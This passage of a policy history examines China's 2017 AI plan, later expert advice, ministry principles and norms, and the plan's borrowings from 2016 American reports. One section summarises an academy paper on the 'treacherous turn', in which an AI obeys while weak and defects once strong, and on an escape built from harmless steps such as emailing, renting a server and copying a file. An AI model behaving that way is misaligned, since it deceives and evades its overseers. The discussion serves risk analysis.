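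When another LessWrong user asked Wei Dai what the phrase meant, he replied that *yihua* in China usually refers to Marx's theory of alienation, which probably explains the English translation. He had searched for the whole phrase and found little apart from the plan itself. He guessed that the drafters meant robots developing "alien/unaligned values", that is, goals that conflict with people's.

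The grammar supports Wei Dai's reading, because the robots seem to be what changes. The context also supports it. The drafters paired the phrase with safety supervision and called both major international problems, and machines that no longer share human goals would be a problem for every country. But if the drafters feared this, it is odd that they used a rare phrase once and then gave social ethics as their long-term concern. Wei Dai also said clearly that he was guessing.

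In Marx's theory, workers under capitalism lose control of their work and of what they make, and both become a foreign power opposed to them. Applied to AI, this might mean that people lose their sense of purpose, or their livelihoods, to machines. A friend of the user who had questioned Wei Dai thought the phrase referred to people who lose their jobs to robots. Chinese philosophers write about AI in these terms. In *Artificial Intelligence and the New Alienation of Human Beings*, Sun (2022) treats alienation as an existing or imminent risk and hopes that humans and intelligent machines can evolve together. Sun had also written the chapter on ethics in Jin's book, so at least one philosopher with links to Xu's circle knew this vocabulary.

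This interpretation is difficult, however, because human beings are alienated in Sun's title, while in the plan it is robots. The drafters also wrote about unemployment in ordinary language elsewhere, so they did not need a philosophical term for it. NEDO's translators kept the characters of *yihua* instead of using *sogai*, the usual Japanese word for alienation in Marx's sense. That counts slightly against the Marxian interpretation, but translators may also copy characters when they are unsure what a phrase means.

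The phrase might instead refer to malfunction. Chinese writers sometimes use *yihua* loosely for anything that departs from its proper purpose, as in "*yihua* of power", which means officials abusing power meant for the public. In this sense, *yihua* would cover a robot that behaved abnormally or that someone put to harmful use. This reading fits the plan's call for safety rules for robots. But Chinese has an ordinary word for a mechanical fault, *guzhang*, and a fault in a service robot is hardly a major problem for international research.

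These interpretations overlap. Marx described a product that becomes an independent power over the people who made it, and a robot that escaped its makers' control would be a literal case of this. An official with a Marxist education could have chosen *yihua* for that reason. The term therefore most likely has the broad meaning that robots might depart from human purposes, whether through a fault or because they had acquired goals of their own. A reference to unhappy or unemployed workers is the least likely interpretation.

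Even if Wei Dai was right, the five-character phrase commits China to very little. It calls only for research, and the plan neither assigns that research to a ministry or laboratory nor includes the subject in its lists of research topics.

### How much of the plan deals with risk

A rough count of Chinese characters gives some idea of the weight of these passages. The whole plan has about 19,500.

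| Passage | Characters | Share of the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Opening paragraph on uncertainties | 170 | 0.9% |
| Measure on laws and ethics | 365 | 1.9% |
| Measure on safety supervision | 455 | 2.3% |
| Section on military and civilian cooperation | 265 | 1.4% |
| Section on public security | 290 | 1.5% |
| Sentence on social stability in the opening analysis | 90 | 0.5% |

The three main passages on risk make up about 5 per cent of the plan. The share rises to about 8 per cent if we add the rule-making deadlines, worker retraining, the safety-testing platform and a few shorter clauses. The plan gives risk more space than its separate sections on defence and public security combined.

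However, the length of the plan's treatment of a topic doesn't reliably show its priority. The State Council mentions national defence 11 times in the plan, including in its guiding principles and its aims for 2025 and 2030. It wanted AI to support military command, war-gaming and equipment, and civilian researchers to join defence projects. The opening paragraph on risk refers to the norms of international relations, but nothing in the plan would limit autonomous weapons.

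There is a sharper conflict between the plan's concern for privacy and its support for surveillance. The drafters listed breaches of privacy among AI's harms, but in the paragraph before, they praised AI's ability to grasp changes in the public's thinking and psychology "in a timely manner" and called it irreplaceable for maintaining social stability. In the section on public security, they called for police products that combine sensors, video analysis and biometric identification, though more than a third of that section concerns food safety and natural disasters. Creemers and colleagues reported that the authorities were already using facial recognition to track down criminals and dissidents.

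The plan has no rule for deciding between privacy and policing when they conflict. Its call for heavier penalties appears in a sentence about industry self-discipline, and no clause in the plan restricts what the police may collect. Under the plan, AI could count as "controllable" while helping the state watch its citizens, provided that companies did not misuse the data.

The word for risk, *fengxian*, occurs 12 times in the plan, but only seven of these refer to risks from AI. In four others, the drafters wanted to use AI to counter risks in finance, industry, government and dealings between strangers. The remaining one is part of the Chinese term for venture capital.

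### Real commitment or set phrases

There is a good case that the State Council meant what it wrote about near-term harms. The 2017 plan has two detailed measures and three deadlines, whereas the national plan for "Internet Plus" AI, published 14 months earlier, had no section on ethics. The 2017 plan also mentions interpretability, design accountability and tests for uncertainty, which boilerplate does not usually include. Two of the plan's translators, Paul Triolo and Graham Webster, called its recognition that AI needed regulation and ethical principles "uncommonly foresighted", though they expected the rules to reflect the Chinese government's ideology.

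Xu's foreword to the book edited by Jin offers some support from inside the process. Xu, who advised on the planning from September 2016, recalled that the authorities had "repeatedly urged" the experts to pay attention to AI's effect on human life. But Xu wrote this after the plan was out and had reason to present its preparation well. An "effect on human life" could also mean almost anything, including benefits such as better hospitals.

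Other parts of the text do look formulaic. The drafters asked for "safe, reliable and controllable" AI without saying what would make a system unsafe. Wei Dai marked the instruction to be "problem-oriented" as a standard political slogan. At the end of the plan, the State Council treated public concern about AI partly as a matter for propaganda. It wanted propaganda to make the healthy development of AI a consensus across society. It also wanted officials to guide public opinion promptly so that they could deal better with AI's social, ethical and legal challenges.

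The plan's handling of conflicts between growth and safety is more revealing than its vocabulary. One sentence on the overall strategy calls on officials to realise AI's potential and guard against its risks, both to the greatest possible extent. These aims sometimes conflict. The plan sets a target for the size of the industry but does not tell an official how to decide whether to delay a profitable but poorly tested product.

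The commitment was therefore real for harms that officials could already see, but weak wherever acting on it would slow growth. The plan turned job losses, accident liability and product testing into tasks that ministries could carry out and outsiders could later check. It contains too little on long-term risk to be accused even of making empty promises. Its only reference to machines that people could no longer control is the phrase *jiqiren yihua*, and the drafters did not claim to have a policy on them.

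## What leaders were told and what the ministries issued, 2017 to 2022

After the State Council released the 2017 plan, experts had several chances to raise the risks of AI with leaders. They sat on an advisory committee, lectured to the legislature and the Politburo, and helped write national principles and ethical norms. Near-term harms came up regularly. The official documents mentioned longer-term dangers only twice, in a 2019 clause on future AI and a 2021 sentence on human control. Neither document gave officials a way to punish a company for ignoring it.

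### The Strategic Advisory Committee

When Wang Zhigang announced the Strategic Advisory Committee in November 2017, he said it would advise on "major deployments" in AI, according to Ben Murphy, who compiled CSET's profiles of the members. One member, Min Wanli, told a business newspaper that the committee would give the government strategic guidance, particularly on developing the AI industry.

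The membership suited that purpose. Seventeen of the 27 members, including the head, Pan Yunhe, were academicians of the Chinese Academy of Engineering or the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Three others were researchers, two were professors, and five came from industry: Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, the speech-recognition company iFlytek and the chip designer Horizon Robotics. All six people who had led strands of the engineering academy's AI 2.0 project were members. The engineers who had proposed the plan were now advising on how to carry it out and had little reason to question its priorities.

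Xue Lan, a professor at Tsinghua University, was the only member known mainly for work on public policy. He has a doctorate in engineering and public policy from Carnegie Mellon University and studies innovation policy and crisis management. Tsinghua University's *Lan Xue* also lists him as a counsellor to the State Council, China's cabinet, which gives him another way to advise it. He and perhaps some of the company members could argue that near-term harms needed rules.

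Nobody on the committee was known for warning about superintelligence. Zhou Zhihua was not a member, nor were Huang Tiejun and Zeng Yi, who had both taken the prospect of very advanced AI seriously. The committee apparently had no philosophers, ethicists or lawyers either. If an official had asked whether general AI might be dangerous, the committee would probably have said, much as Pan did, that it was too remote to plan for.

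These absences may have mattered little, because the full committee may not have done much. Besides the launch, Murphy found media reports of only one event that all the members attended, the annual meeting of the plan's implementation office on 15 February 2019. The office brings together 15 ministries and commissions. A philosopher on the committee might have had few chances to contribute. Members probably had more influence individually, and one of them, Gao Wen, lectured to the Politburo in 2018.

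### Tan Tieniu's lecture to the legislature

Tan Tieniu, then deputy secretary-general of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, gave a lecture on AI to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress on 26 October 2018. The date comes from *CHINA-INTERNAL*, a brief by CCAS, an Indian research centre on China. Because its full text is public, the lecture is the best record of what a leading scientist told powerful people about AI in this period.

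Tan told the legislators that opinion on AI was split between an "angel camp" and a "devil camp". He said the devil camp thought AI was more dangerous than nuclear weapons and feared that it might start a third world war. He then cited a February 2018 report by 14 institutions, including Oxford, Cambridge and the American company OpenAI, about people using AI maliciously, for instance in cyberattacks. The legislators therefore heard that some people were very frightened of AI, but they did not hear Nick Bostrom's argument that a machine might resist its makers because of the goals they had given it.

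Tan's list of possible problems begins with "loss of control over security" in the English translation. The Chinese word is presumably *anquan*, which can also mean "safety", so he could equally have meant losing control over the safety of AI. He did not explain the phrase, and his examples were mostly legal and ethical. Saudi Arabia had granted citizenship to a robot in 2017, which raised the question of whether an AI system could be a legal person. Lawmakers would also have to decide who owned works created by AI, how traffic law applied to driverless cars, and what to do about bias and privacy.

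Among the things that "some people mistakenly believe", he included the ideas that robots would rule the world within 30 years with humans as their slaves, and that AI had already reached the level of a five-year-old child. He said such misconceptions would harm the development of AI, and he asked for more popular science to calm the public. This was a fair answer to the more sensational articles of the time, but not to the essays that Zhao Tingyang and Zhou Zhihua had published earlier that year, whose arguments did not depend on a predicted date.

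Tan said research on general AI was still in its "starting phase", since AI systems had become good at perception and learning but remained very weak at abstraction and reasoning. In his words, they had IQ but not EQ. He pointed out, though, that DeepMind was working towards general AI and that Microsoft had put more than 100 scientists into a laboratory for it. He called the move from specialised to general AI an inevitable trend, and machines with all-round human-level intelligence the "grand ultimate goal" of the field, but by 2022 he had turned against that goal.

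Tan's examples included AutoML, a Google system from 2017 that creates machine-learning systems automatically. He described it only as a way to save on staff and reduce manual work. AutoML was far too limited to be dangerous, but it deserved more attention as an early case of AI helping to design AI, which is how the self-improvement scenario begins.

He gave competition much more space than risk, and supported it with figures.

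| Measure cited by Tan | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | 1,040 | 2,039 |
| People working in AI, early 2017 | More than 50,000 | More than 850,000 |
| High-quality papers on AI | 248 | 1,325 |
| Authors of papers in indexed journals | 2,267 | 4,804 |

Tan said China published more AI papers than any other country but ranked only 34th by how often other researchers cited them. No Chinese company was among the top ten makers of AI chips. He reminded the legislators of the American ban on sales to ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company that depended on American parts, and called for an "independent and controllable" system of innovation. "Controllable" here meant that foreigners could not cut it off. He ended by urging China to run "at top speed".

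Two of Tan's eight recommendations dealt mainly with risk. He asked for laws and an open, transparent system for supervising AI, and for research on its effects on national security, jobs, ethics and privacy. He mentioned the Asilomar principles as an example of how seriously Americans and Europeans took such questions. He said China's lawmaking and risk management lagged behind its technology, and that this lag might seriously constrain the industry. Policy scholars had made the same argument for rules. It was a good argument to put to legislators, who could act on it, and it gave them no reason to slow anything down.

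Tan kept working on ethics. In *人工智能伦理问题的现状分析与对策*, Zhang Zhaoxiang, Zhang Jiyu and Tan (2021) proposed a governance system combining education, ethical norms, technical tools, law and international cooperation.

### The Politburo study session

On 31 October 2018, five days after Tan's lecture, the Politburo held a study session on AI. At these sessions, an expert lectures to the Party's top leaders and then Xi Jinping speaks. CSET (2025) says the sessions happen roughly every six weeks, and that the Politburo did not devote another one to AI until April 2025. So this was probably the best opportunity any scientist had in those years to warn the whole leadership at once.

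The scientist was Gao Wen of Peking University, who had led the cross-media strand of the AI 2.0 project. Xinhua's report, in DigiChina's translation, says only that he explained the issue and gave his opinions and suggestions. He may have discussed loss of control, or only chips and algorithms. Gao later co-wrote research on the dangers of general AI, but that is not evidence of what he thought in 2018 or of what he told the Politburo.

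In remarks that Xinhua reported at length, Xi called AI a strategic technology with a "lead goose" effect, meaning that it pulls other technologies along, and said it would help China gain the initiative in global competition. He wanted core technologies to be firmly in Chinese hands and urged scientists to advance boldly into the "no man's land" at the frontier of research. This was close to the opposite of Zhou Zhihua's advice to leave strong AI alone, although Xi was speaking about research in general and probably did not have Zhou in mind.

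Xi discussed risk near the end, in a passage on public services and social governance. Just after calling for the deep application of AI in public security, he said that officials must do more to analyze and prevent potential risks and ensure that AI was "secure, reliable, and controllable". He also called for research on legal, ethical and social issues, and for laws, institutions and ethical principles to ensure AI's "healthy development".

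The scholar Yiyi Lu, whom DigiChina quotes, wrote in 2007 that study sessions also send signals to lower officials. After October 2018, an official who wanted money for research on AI ethics could quote these sentences from the general secretary to support the request.

The sentences are weak evidence that experts had influenced Xi. The State Council had already used the same three adjectives in the 2017 plan, where DigiChina translated them as "safe, reliable, and controllable". Xi did not say which risks he meant, and he set no tasks beyond those in the plan. Officials had presumably prepared his remarks before he heard Gao speak.

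### The industry ministry's action plan

The ministries had started issuing documents before either lecture. On 12 December 2017 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published its three-year action plan for the AI industry, which covers eight groups of products, from drones to translation software, as well as chips, sensors and smart factories. In DigiChina's translation, the plan sets unusually exact targets for 2020, including that facial recognition in complex, changing scenes would identify people correctly more than 90 per cent of the time and that smart televisions would have over 90 per cent of the market.

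The ministry treated safety as a matter of product quality. Systems for reading medical scans were to miss fewer than 1 per cent of cases and raise false alarms in fewer than 5 per cent. Drones were to avoid restricted airspace automatically. An outside body was to test the reliability and safety of important products, and companies were to share information about weaknesses that hackers might exploit. Such targets can protect people better than a statement of values, because inspectors can measure whether products meet them.

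But the ministry set no comparable target for privacy or bias, and it did not discuss ethics, although the State Council had listed breaches of privacy among AI's harms five months earlier. It mentioned laws and regulations only as a subject for research that would create a good environment for the industry it was responsible for. It set accuracy targets for facial recognition, the technology that worried privacy experts most, and expected more use of it in security.

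### The Governance Committee and its eight principles

The Ministry of Science and Technology was more interested in ethics. In February or March 2019 (accounts differ), the plan's implementation office, which the ministry ran, set up the Governance Committee. The committee's chair, Xue Lan, said its job was to research policy recommendations and find areas for international cooperation.

It was a very different group from the Strategic Advisory Committee. DigiChina lists seven members:

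- Xue Lan, the policy scholar from Tsinghua University
- Li Renhan of Shanghai University
- Gao Qiqi of the East China University of Political Science and Law
- Huang Tiejun, the Peking University scientist who had hoped that humanity might merge with a "superbrain"
- Zeng Yi, who was then leading work on the Beijing AI Principles
- Zhou Bowen of the online retailer JD.com
- Yin Qi of Megvii, a facial recognition company

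At least two of the seven, Huang and Zeng, thought that machines might one day surpass people and that this needed study. The ministry had not appointed anyone known for that view to the larger committee. Companies also had input, and one of them sold a kind of product the privacy rules would cover. MERICS's *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, an analysis from a German institute that studies China, describes a web of public and private players and interests behind China's ethics documents.

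The committee asked for suggestions online and consulted other experts. The investor Kai-Fu Lee reportedly sent written recommendations. On 17 June 2019 the committee published eight principles under the subtitle "Develop Responsible Artificial Intelligence". They cover harmony with human values, fairness, inclusion, privacy, safety and controllability, shared responsibility, open collaboration and "agile governance", which means adjusting the rules as the technology changes.

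*China issues 8 principles for AI governance* (Liu, 2019) reports that, at the launch, Xue denied that lax regulation explained the fast growth of China's AI. Zeng said that Beijing and Shanghai, the ministry's first pilot zones for AI, would find more concrete ways to apply the principles. *New principles in place for future AI growth* (Zhang, 2019) described the document as a framework for scientists and lawmakers, which implies that others would still have to write the rules.

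The last principle contains the clause most relevant to long-term risk. In DigiChina's translation, it calls for continued work to research and anticipate "potential future risks from increasingly advanced AI", and says that AI should always move in a direction "beneficial to society". The Chinese text is a little stronger, because it says AI should benefit humanity (*renlei*) rather than society, and it applies the word "future" to the AI rather than to the risks. The committee was therefore writing about more advanced systems that did not yet exist.

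The clause closely resembles the last of the Beijing principles, which Zeng's group had published about three weeks earlier. The main difference is that the Beijing text mentions general AI and superintelligence, while the national one refers only to "more advanced AI". Zeng worked on both documents, so he is the most likely link between them. But Huang could also have suggested the clause, and the Governance Committee was already drafting its principles when the Beijing ones appeared. No public draft settles who wrote the clause or why it leaves out "superintelligence".

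Even so, this is the clearest sign before 2022 that concern about long-term risk had affected a national document. A scientist known for this concern was on the small committee that wrote the document, and a sentence in it expresses the concern. The evidence of influence is incomplete by the standard of Sheehan's study of delivery workers, but it is much more direct than anything connecting people known for this concern to the 2017 plan.

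Like its Beijing counterpart, the clause was also cheap, because it assigns the research to nobody.

### The engineering academy's studies of 2021

The engineers had meanwhile begun a consulting project on strategy for the safety (*anquan*) and "independent controllability" of new-generation AI. The Chinese Academy of Engineering's journal published a group of papers from the project in mid-2021. Gao Wen co-wrote two of them, one on general AI and one on ethics.

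The paper on general AI by Liu and colleagues begins with a disagreement among Chinese scientists. Xu Zongben, a mathematician on the Strategic Advisory Committee, thought that AI with autonomous intelligence was decades away. Zhou Zhihua had advised researchers not to pursue strong AI, and Huang had replied in the next issue of the same magazine that people could not stop at weak AI. So Zhou's warning had reached the engineers closest to the government, even if they did not follow it. Huang co-wrote the paper, which supports his position and treats general AI as something that people want and are already building.

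Its account of the danger comes largely from Bostrom. People may eventually be unable to understand a system that improves itself. The system obeys while it is weak but may stop once it is strong, a change Bostrom calls the "treacherous turn". The paper compares the problem to that of an employer who has to rely on a better-informed agent. Tests during early development would not settle whether the system could be trusted later, much as an employer learns little from the good conduct of an employee who knows when the trial period ends. According to the paper, disaster would be the default result if a system's intelligence did increase explosively.

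They suggest writing explicit rules for each action a system may take, monitoring what it does and interrupting it when it goes wrong. They admit that nobody is likely to write rules that cover every situation and work the first time. A series of permitted actions can also add up to a harmful plan. Sending an email, renting a server and copying a file are each harmless alone, but together they could let a system escape.

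The paper also says that China was behind other countries on the safety of general AI, and that its researchers and companies rarely paid attention to the subject. It recommends following the technology closely and discussing a Chinese policy on general AI. The Academy funded the paper, which marks a real change among the engineers since Pan's 2016 article.

The paper on ethics, *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Supervision in China* (Liu, Yang and Gao, 2021), is much more conventional. It discusses lost jobs, faked voices and faces, smart-home devices that leak data, biased algorithms and liability for accidents. It does not discuss general AI. Its closest example to loss of control is an air accident in which, according to the paper, a faulty automatic system prevented the pilots from regaining control of the aircraft.

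They wrote that existing policies mostly promoted industry, and that ethical norms were a "soft" measure without the force of the state behind them. They wanted ethics, policy and law to work together, and they wanted open discussion that included ordinary people. But they warned that very strict laws might discourage small companies, and recommended "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies try out new products under lighter rules while officials watch.

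Other papers in the group show how much *anquan* can cover. *Development of Content Security Based on Artificial Intelligence* (Zhu and Wang, 2021) defines content security partly as ensuring that information meets political, legal and moral requirements. It proposes a large simulator of society for contests over public opinion. *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Cyberspace Security Defense* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2021) is about using AI to stop hackers. One official project on AI *anquan* thus dealt with superintelligence, censorship and cyberattacks, and a minister could have supported it because of any of the three.

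### The ethical norms and human control

On 25 September 2021, a few months after the academy's papers, the Governance Committee published its ethical norms, which the Ministry of Science and Technology posted on its website. The norms have 25 articles and apply to anyone who manages, develops, supplies or uses AI, including government departments. The committee intended them to add detail to the 2019 principles and put those principles into practice.

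The best-known passage is in Article 3, under "controllability and trustworthiness". It requires that people keep full power to make their own decisions, and it allows them to refuse an AI service, stop interacting with AI, or halt the system at any time. In the translation that accompanies CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), it ends, "Ensure that AI is always under human control."

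Sheehan told Colville (2024), in *How China Thinks About AI Safety*, that before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the science ministry was the only part of the Chinese government to refer to such safety issues, and that it had referred explicitly to the loss of human control over AI. He did not name a document, but he probably had the sentence in Article 3 in mind. It is the closest match in what the ministry's committee issued, although it requires control and does not describe how people might lose it.

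Most of the passage is about ordinary users. Someone dealing with an automated bank clerk should be able to ask for a person, and someone who dislikes personalised recommendations should be able to turn them off. Under a later article, suppliers should make this easy. The final sentence is broader, because "always" has no exceptions and would apply to a superintelligence as well as a chatbot. But in its introduction, the ministry says that the drafters considered public concern about privacy, bias, discrimination and fairness, and it does not mention advanced AI.

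The academy's paper on general AI could have influenced the sentence, since Huang worked on both the paper and the norms. But the rest of the norms provide little evidence of this. They contain none of the paper's specific proposals, such as assessing a system's motives as well as its abilities, and they even omit the 2019 clause on more advanced future AI. The closest provision to that clause is Article 8, under which managers should study and monitor the potential risks of AI's development and set up early warnings. Under another article, everyone should avoid both underestimating and exaggerating ethical risks.

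The full Chinese text has some firmer provisions. Under these, developers should not do AI research that violates ethics, and suppliers should prepare for emergencies and be ready to help others intervene in a system that goes wrong. Article 7 forbids people in charge of AI from using their power improperly to infringe others' rights, including privacy, freedom and dignity. The 2017 plan had no such limit on officials.

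The committee used words such as "prohibited" and "must not", but CSET points out that the document describes no means of enforcement and no punishments. The committee kept the job of interpreting the norms and guiding their use. Companies, universities and government departments "may" write more detailed versions. A citizen could not have used the norms to sue a police department that ignored Article 7.

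### Whether the 2020 aim was met

The State Council aimed to have the first norms and rules for some fields of AI by 2020, which was worded so loosely that it would have been hard to miss altogether. On a generous reading, the government met this aim. The Governance Committee's principles came out in 2019, and a few narrow rules also appeared in time, including rules for testing self-driving cars on public roads in 2018 and for labelling synthetic audio and video in 2019. On a stricter reading, the government was late, because the document called "ethical norms" came out almost nine months after the end of 2020.

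The government found it easier to create new bodies than to give them powers. Liu, Yang and Gao report that in July 2019 the leadership approved a plan for a national committee on the ethics of science and technology. The committee would cover all of science, so it would have to divide its attention between AI and other subjects such as gene editing. The science ministry and nine other bodies did not publish general rules for compulsory ethics reviews, *科技伦理审查办法(试行)*, until September 2023.

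In August 2022 Shenzhen's legislature passed a binding regulation on AI, which took effect that November. Its title is about promoting the industry, and its chapter on governance comes after four on research, infrastructure, new uses and support for companies. Nationally, the binding rules for companies were the internet regulator's rules on algorithms. Writing for the Carnegie Endowment in 2023, Sheehan listed China's three most concrete and impactful regulations on algorithms and AI, and none of the ethics documents was among them.

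Part of the reason is how responsibility for AI was divided. Sheehan (2022), in *China's New AI Governance Initiatives Shouldn't Be Ignored*, distinguished three approaches within the Chinese government. As Digital Watch's *China's attempts to regulate AI* summarises them, the internet regulator wrote rules for algorithms, the research academy CAICT worked on tests for "trustworthy AI", and the science ministry wrote ethical guidelines and invited companies to set up their own review committees. The regulator clearly led, and Sheehan told Colville that from 2021 to mid-2023 the government treated AI regulation as a matter of managing public opinion. The science ministry had listened to the scientists who worried about losing control of AI and could publish their wording, but it left companies to police themselves.

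## Where the plan's safety clauses came from

The State Council wrote the 2017 plan to promote growth and compete with other countries, but the plan also has clauses on ethics, liability and testing. Their wording suggests that they came mainly from two sources. Earlier Chinese technology plans already had standard passages on security and law, and two American government documents of October 2016 contain language on testing and ethics that reappears in the plan. The Party's concern with stability explains some of the rest, while warnings about superintelligence explain very little.

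These explanations can overlap. An engineer on the drafting team may have copied an American sentence, and a Party official may have approved it because it seemed useful for keeping order. But each explanation predicts something different about the text.

### AlphaGo, Baidu and the decision to have a plan

In many accounts, the Go program AlphaGo prompted the plan. The claim goes back to a *New York Times* report from the time of the plan's release, based partly on interviews with two unnamed professors who had advised the government on AI. According to Quartz, the professors said that AlphaGo's victories over top players had "played a role" in the plan's ambitions. AlphaGo had beaten the South Korean champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 and the Chinese champion Ke Jie in May 2017.

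Later accounts make stronger claims. In 2017 CNAS, an American security think tank, published an article saying that the games had galvanised China's politicians. Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S* cited the *Times* when it described a "Sputnik moment", a reference to the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957. The investor Kai-Fu Lee popularised the phrase in a 2018 book, although in an extract published by the Asia Society he applies it to people in Beijing's technology district. A paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, which draws on Lee's book, traces the whole strategy to Xi Jinping's personal reaction to the defeat. None of these accounts names the two professors or quotes an official.

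AlphaGo could not have started the planning, because the engineering academy approved its AI 2.0 project a month before the public first heard of AlphaGo in January 2016. Ding reports that the government made AI 2.0 a national "megaproject" in February 2017, before AlphaGo defeated Ke Jie.

AlphaGo may still have helped the engineers win over the leadership. *The Chinese approach to artificial intelligence* (Roberts, Cowls and colleagues, 2020) reports that more than 280 million people in China watched the match with Lee Sedol live. The Party's General Office asked experts for advice on AI the day the match ended, and four months later the leadership quickly accepted the academicians' proposal. But AlphaGo's win only explains why leaders were in a hurry, since it gave them no reason to write about privacy or liability.

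Companies had also asked for a national programme before AlphaGo. On 9 March 2015, a year before Lee Sedol's first game, Robin Li, the head of Baidu, proposed a state-funded "China Brain" project. Li was a member of the national advisory body that meets each March alongside the legislature. According to the Chinese news site Huanqiu, he compared the project to the Manhattan Project, the Apollo programme and the Human Genome Project. He wanted a shared platform with hundreds of thousands of servers, open to any organisation taking part, and said China was close enough to the leaders in AI to overtake them. In Huanqiu's report, he said that AI would speed up drug discovery, factory automation and the use of unmanned weapons, but mentioned no dangers.

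Li's proposal resembles the 2017 plan's industrial side, and Baidu benefited from Chinese policy. Quartz reports that in February 2017 the state's economic planners agreed to fund a deep-learning laboratory led by the company. Companies may also have welcomed the plan's calls for self-regulation and for a legal basis for self-driving cars, but there is no record of them asking for either clause. Nothing in Li's speech would have led an official to add safety tests.

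### Earlier Chinese plans

If the safety clauses were routine, similar ones should appear in plans for other technologies, in much the same place and just as vaguely worded. Ding argues more generally that crucial elements of the 2017 plan come from older science plans, above all the State Council's plan for 2006 to 2020, which launched sixteen megaprojects and called for more home-grown innovation. He also compares AI with biotechnology, where the state began with a modest research programme in the 1980s, then set up a coordinating centre and thirty key laboratories.

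Ding's comparison is about money and organisation. For safety, a closer precedent is the State Council's August 2015 action outline on big data. One of its three main tasks was to strengthen security, and its supporting policies included laws and standards. In the passage on laws, the State Council called for tighter management and punishment of data misuse and infringements of privacy. In the AI plan two years later, it called for heavier penalties for data misuse, infringements of privacy and breaches of ethics. The drafters seem to have reused a stock sentence and added ethics.

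Even the "Internet Plus" AI plan of May 2016 had no section on ethics, and Ding describes the 2017 plan as the first in which the Chinese government outlined measures for AI safety. Routine therefore cannot explain the safety clauses, and the drafters probably found new material between May 2016 and July 2017.

### The American documents of October 2016

In October 2016, about six weeks after the academy's experts first met to discuss the strategy, the White House released two reports from the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates American science policy. *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) covered public policy, and *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016) set priorities for federal research. Ding writes that Chinese searches for AI on Baidu rose sharply when the first report came out, and that other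 analysts had noticed similarities between the American reports and China's plan.

| Subject | American documents | China's 2017 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Low-paid workers most at risk; retraining | Research on affected jobs; lifelong training; help for people who lose work |
| Early rules | Self-driving cars and drones | Self-driving cars and service robots |
| Monitoring | Follow AI worldwide for early warning of important changes | Forecast and track AI; set up monitoring and early warning |
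| Responsibility | "Accountability-by-design" | Accountability for design, supervision of use |
| Moral judgement | Future systems that handle ethical issues at multiple levels of judgement | A "multi-level" structure for moral judgement |
| Testing | Measures including complexity, risk and uncertainty, explainability and economic impact | Tests of complexity, risk, uncertainty, interpretability and potential economic impact |
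| Weapons | Follow humanitarian law; write a single government policy | No limits |
| Superintelligence | Little effect on current policy; some research | No mention |

The first three rows are weak evidence, since almost any government writing about AI in 2016 would have mentioned jobs and self-driving cars.

The row on testing is much stronger evidence. The American list has eight entries, and the Chinese drafters left out accuracy, trust, unintended bias and comparison with human performance but kept the rest in the same order. Both lists end with economic impact, which is an odd thing to include among technical tests.

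The American research plan also makes sense of the "multi-level" structure, which the Chinese drafters did not explain. It describes future AI systems that would use fast rules for urgent cases, slower reasoning to justify their actions, and longer social processes to stay in line with cultural norms. "Accountability-by-design" is a looser match, but it comes from the same chapter on ethics.

Some similarities must have another cause. The American research plan devotes one of its strategies to collaboration between humans and AI, which resembles Pan Yunhe's "hybrid-augmented intelligence". But the academy's project was already under way by then, so Pan did not need to get the idea from the Americans.

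Ding warns against "mirror-imaging", the assumption that another country interprets events the way one's own would. The warning is a good reason not to conclude that Chinese leaders shared American motives, but it is a weaker objection to the claim that someone copied a list.

### What the Americans said about superintelligence

In *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, the National Science and Technology Council discussed the self-improvement scenario and the fear that people could lose control. It thought general AI was at least decades away. It concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy", because the government should do almost exactly the same things whether or not the fears were justified. It thought the best preparation was to address existing security, privacy and safety problems and to fund some research on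 what might come later.

This argument is persuasive for research on reliable systems, which is useful whether or not the danger is real. It is less persuasive for measures that make sense only if the danger is real, such as limits on how capable a system may become. Those measures might also take years to negotiate, so a government that waited for clearer evidence could act too late.

*White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), by MIRI, a Californian institute that studies the dangers of very advanced AI, shows that President Obama held a similar view. He had told his national security team to worry more about near-term threats, but thought it prudent to look for signs that general AI was approaching.

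The American research plan was more specific. It called for research on the safety of systems that can rewrite their own software, including ways to confine them during evaluation and to check that they still follow their designers' goals. If the Chinese drafters worked from this document, as the list of tests suggests, they left out an officially approved passage on loss of control while using the material around it.

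That is better evidence of a deliberate choice than the plan's omission alone. The drafters may have accepted the American argument that near-term measures were enough, or agreed with Pan that general AI was remote. "Robot alienation", the plan's obscure phrase for a problem needing international research, may come from the American passage, but that passage has no matching phrase.

Some ideas from worried researchers may also have reached Beijing through the American documents. The council's research plan quotes *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, the paper that accompanied the open letter signed by Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. According to MIRI, the policy report cited one of MIRI's papers and discussed the open problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. If ideas did reach the Chinese plan this way, they included the advice on testing and accountability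 but not the warnings about superintelligence.

### Stability and control

Roberts and colleagues read the plan as a response to three opportunities: to compete internationally, to keep the economy growing and to govern society more closely. They accept that the government knew about AI's ethical problems, but they expect its strategy to depend largely on how far its own interests outweigh these concerns. Sheehan likewise finds that the overriding goal of the later AI regulations was to make the technology serve the Party's agenda, especially its control of information.

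If this concern produced the 2017 clauses, they should deal mainly with dangers to the state, and several do. The State Council listed social stability among the things AI might affect, began the measure on supervision with national security and state secrets, and put no limits on what the police could collect.

The clauses on jobs also fit a concern for political stability. Roberts and colleagues explain that public support for the Party depends partly on rising living standards, so mass unemployment would be a political danger as well as a hardship. They cite a later estimate that automation might displace 100 million manufacturing workers by 2030. The plan's sentence about retraining could have come from worry about unrest or from the influence of the American report.

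But the State Council's plan includes no rule on what news an algorithm may show people, though this was the Party's main worry about algorithms at the time. In December 2016 the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, argued that human editors were needed even more in an age of algorithms, and state media attacked the news app Toutiao through the spring and summer of 2017.

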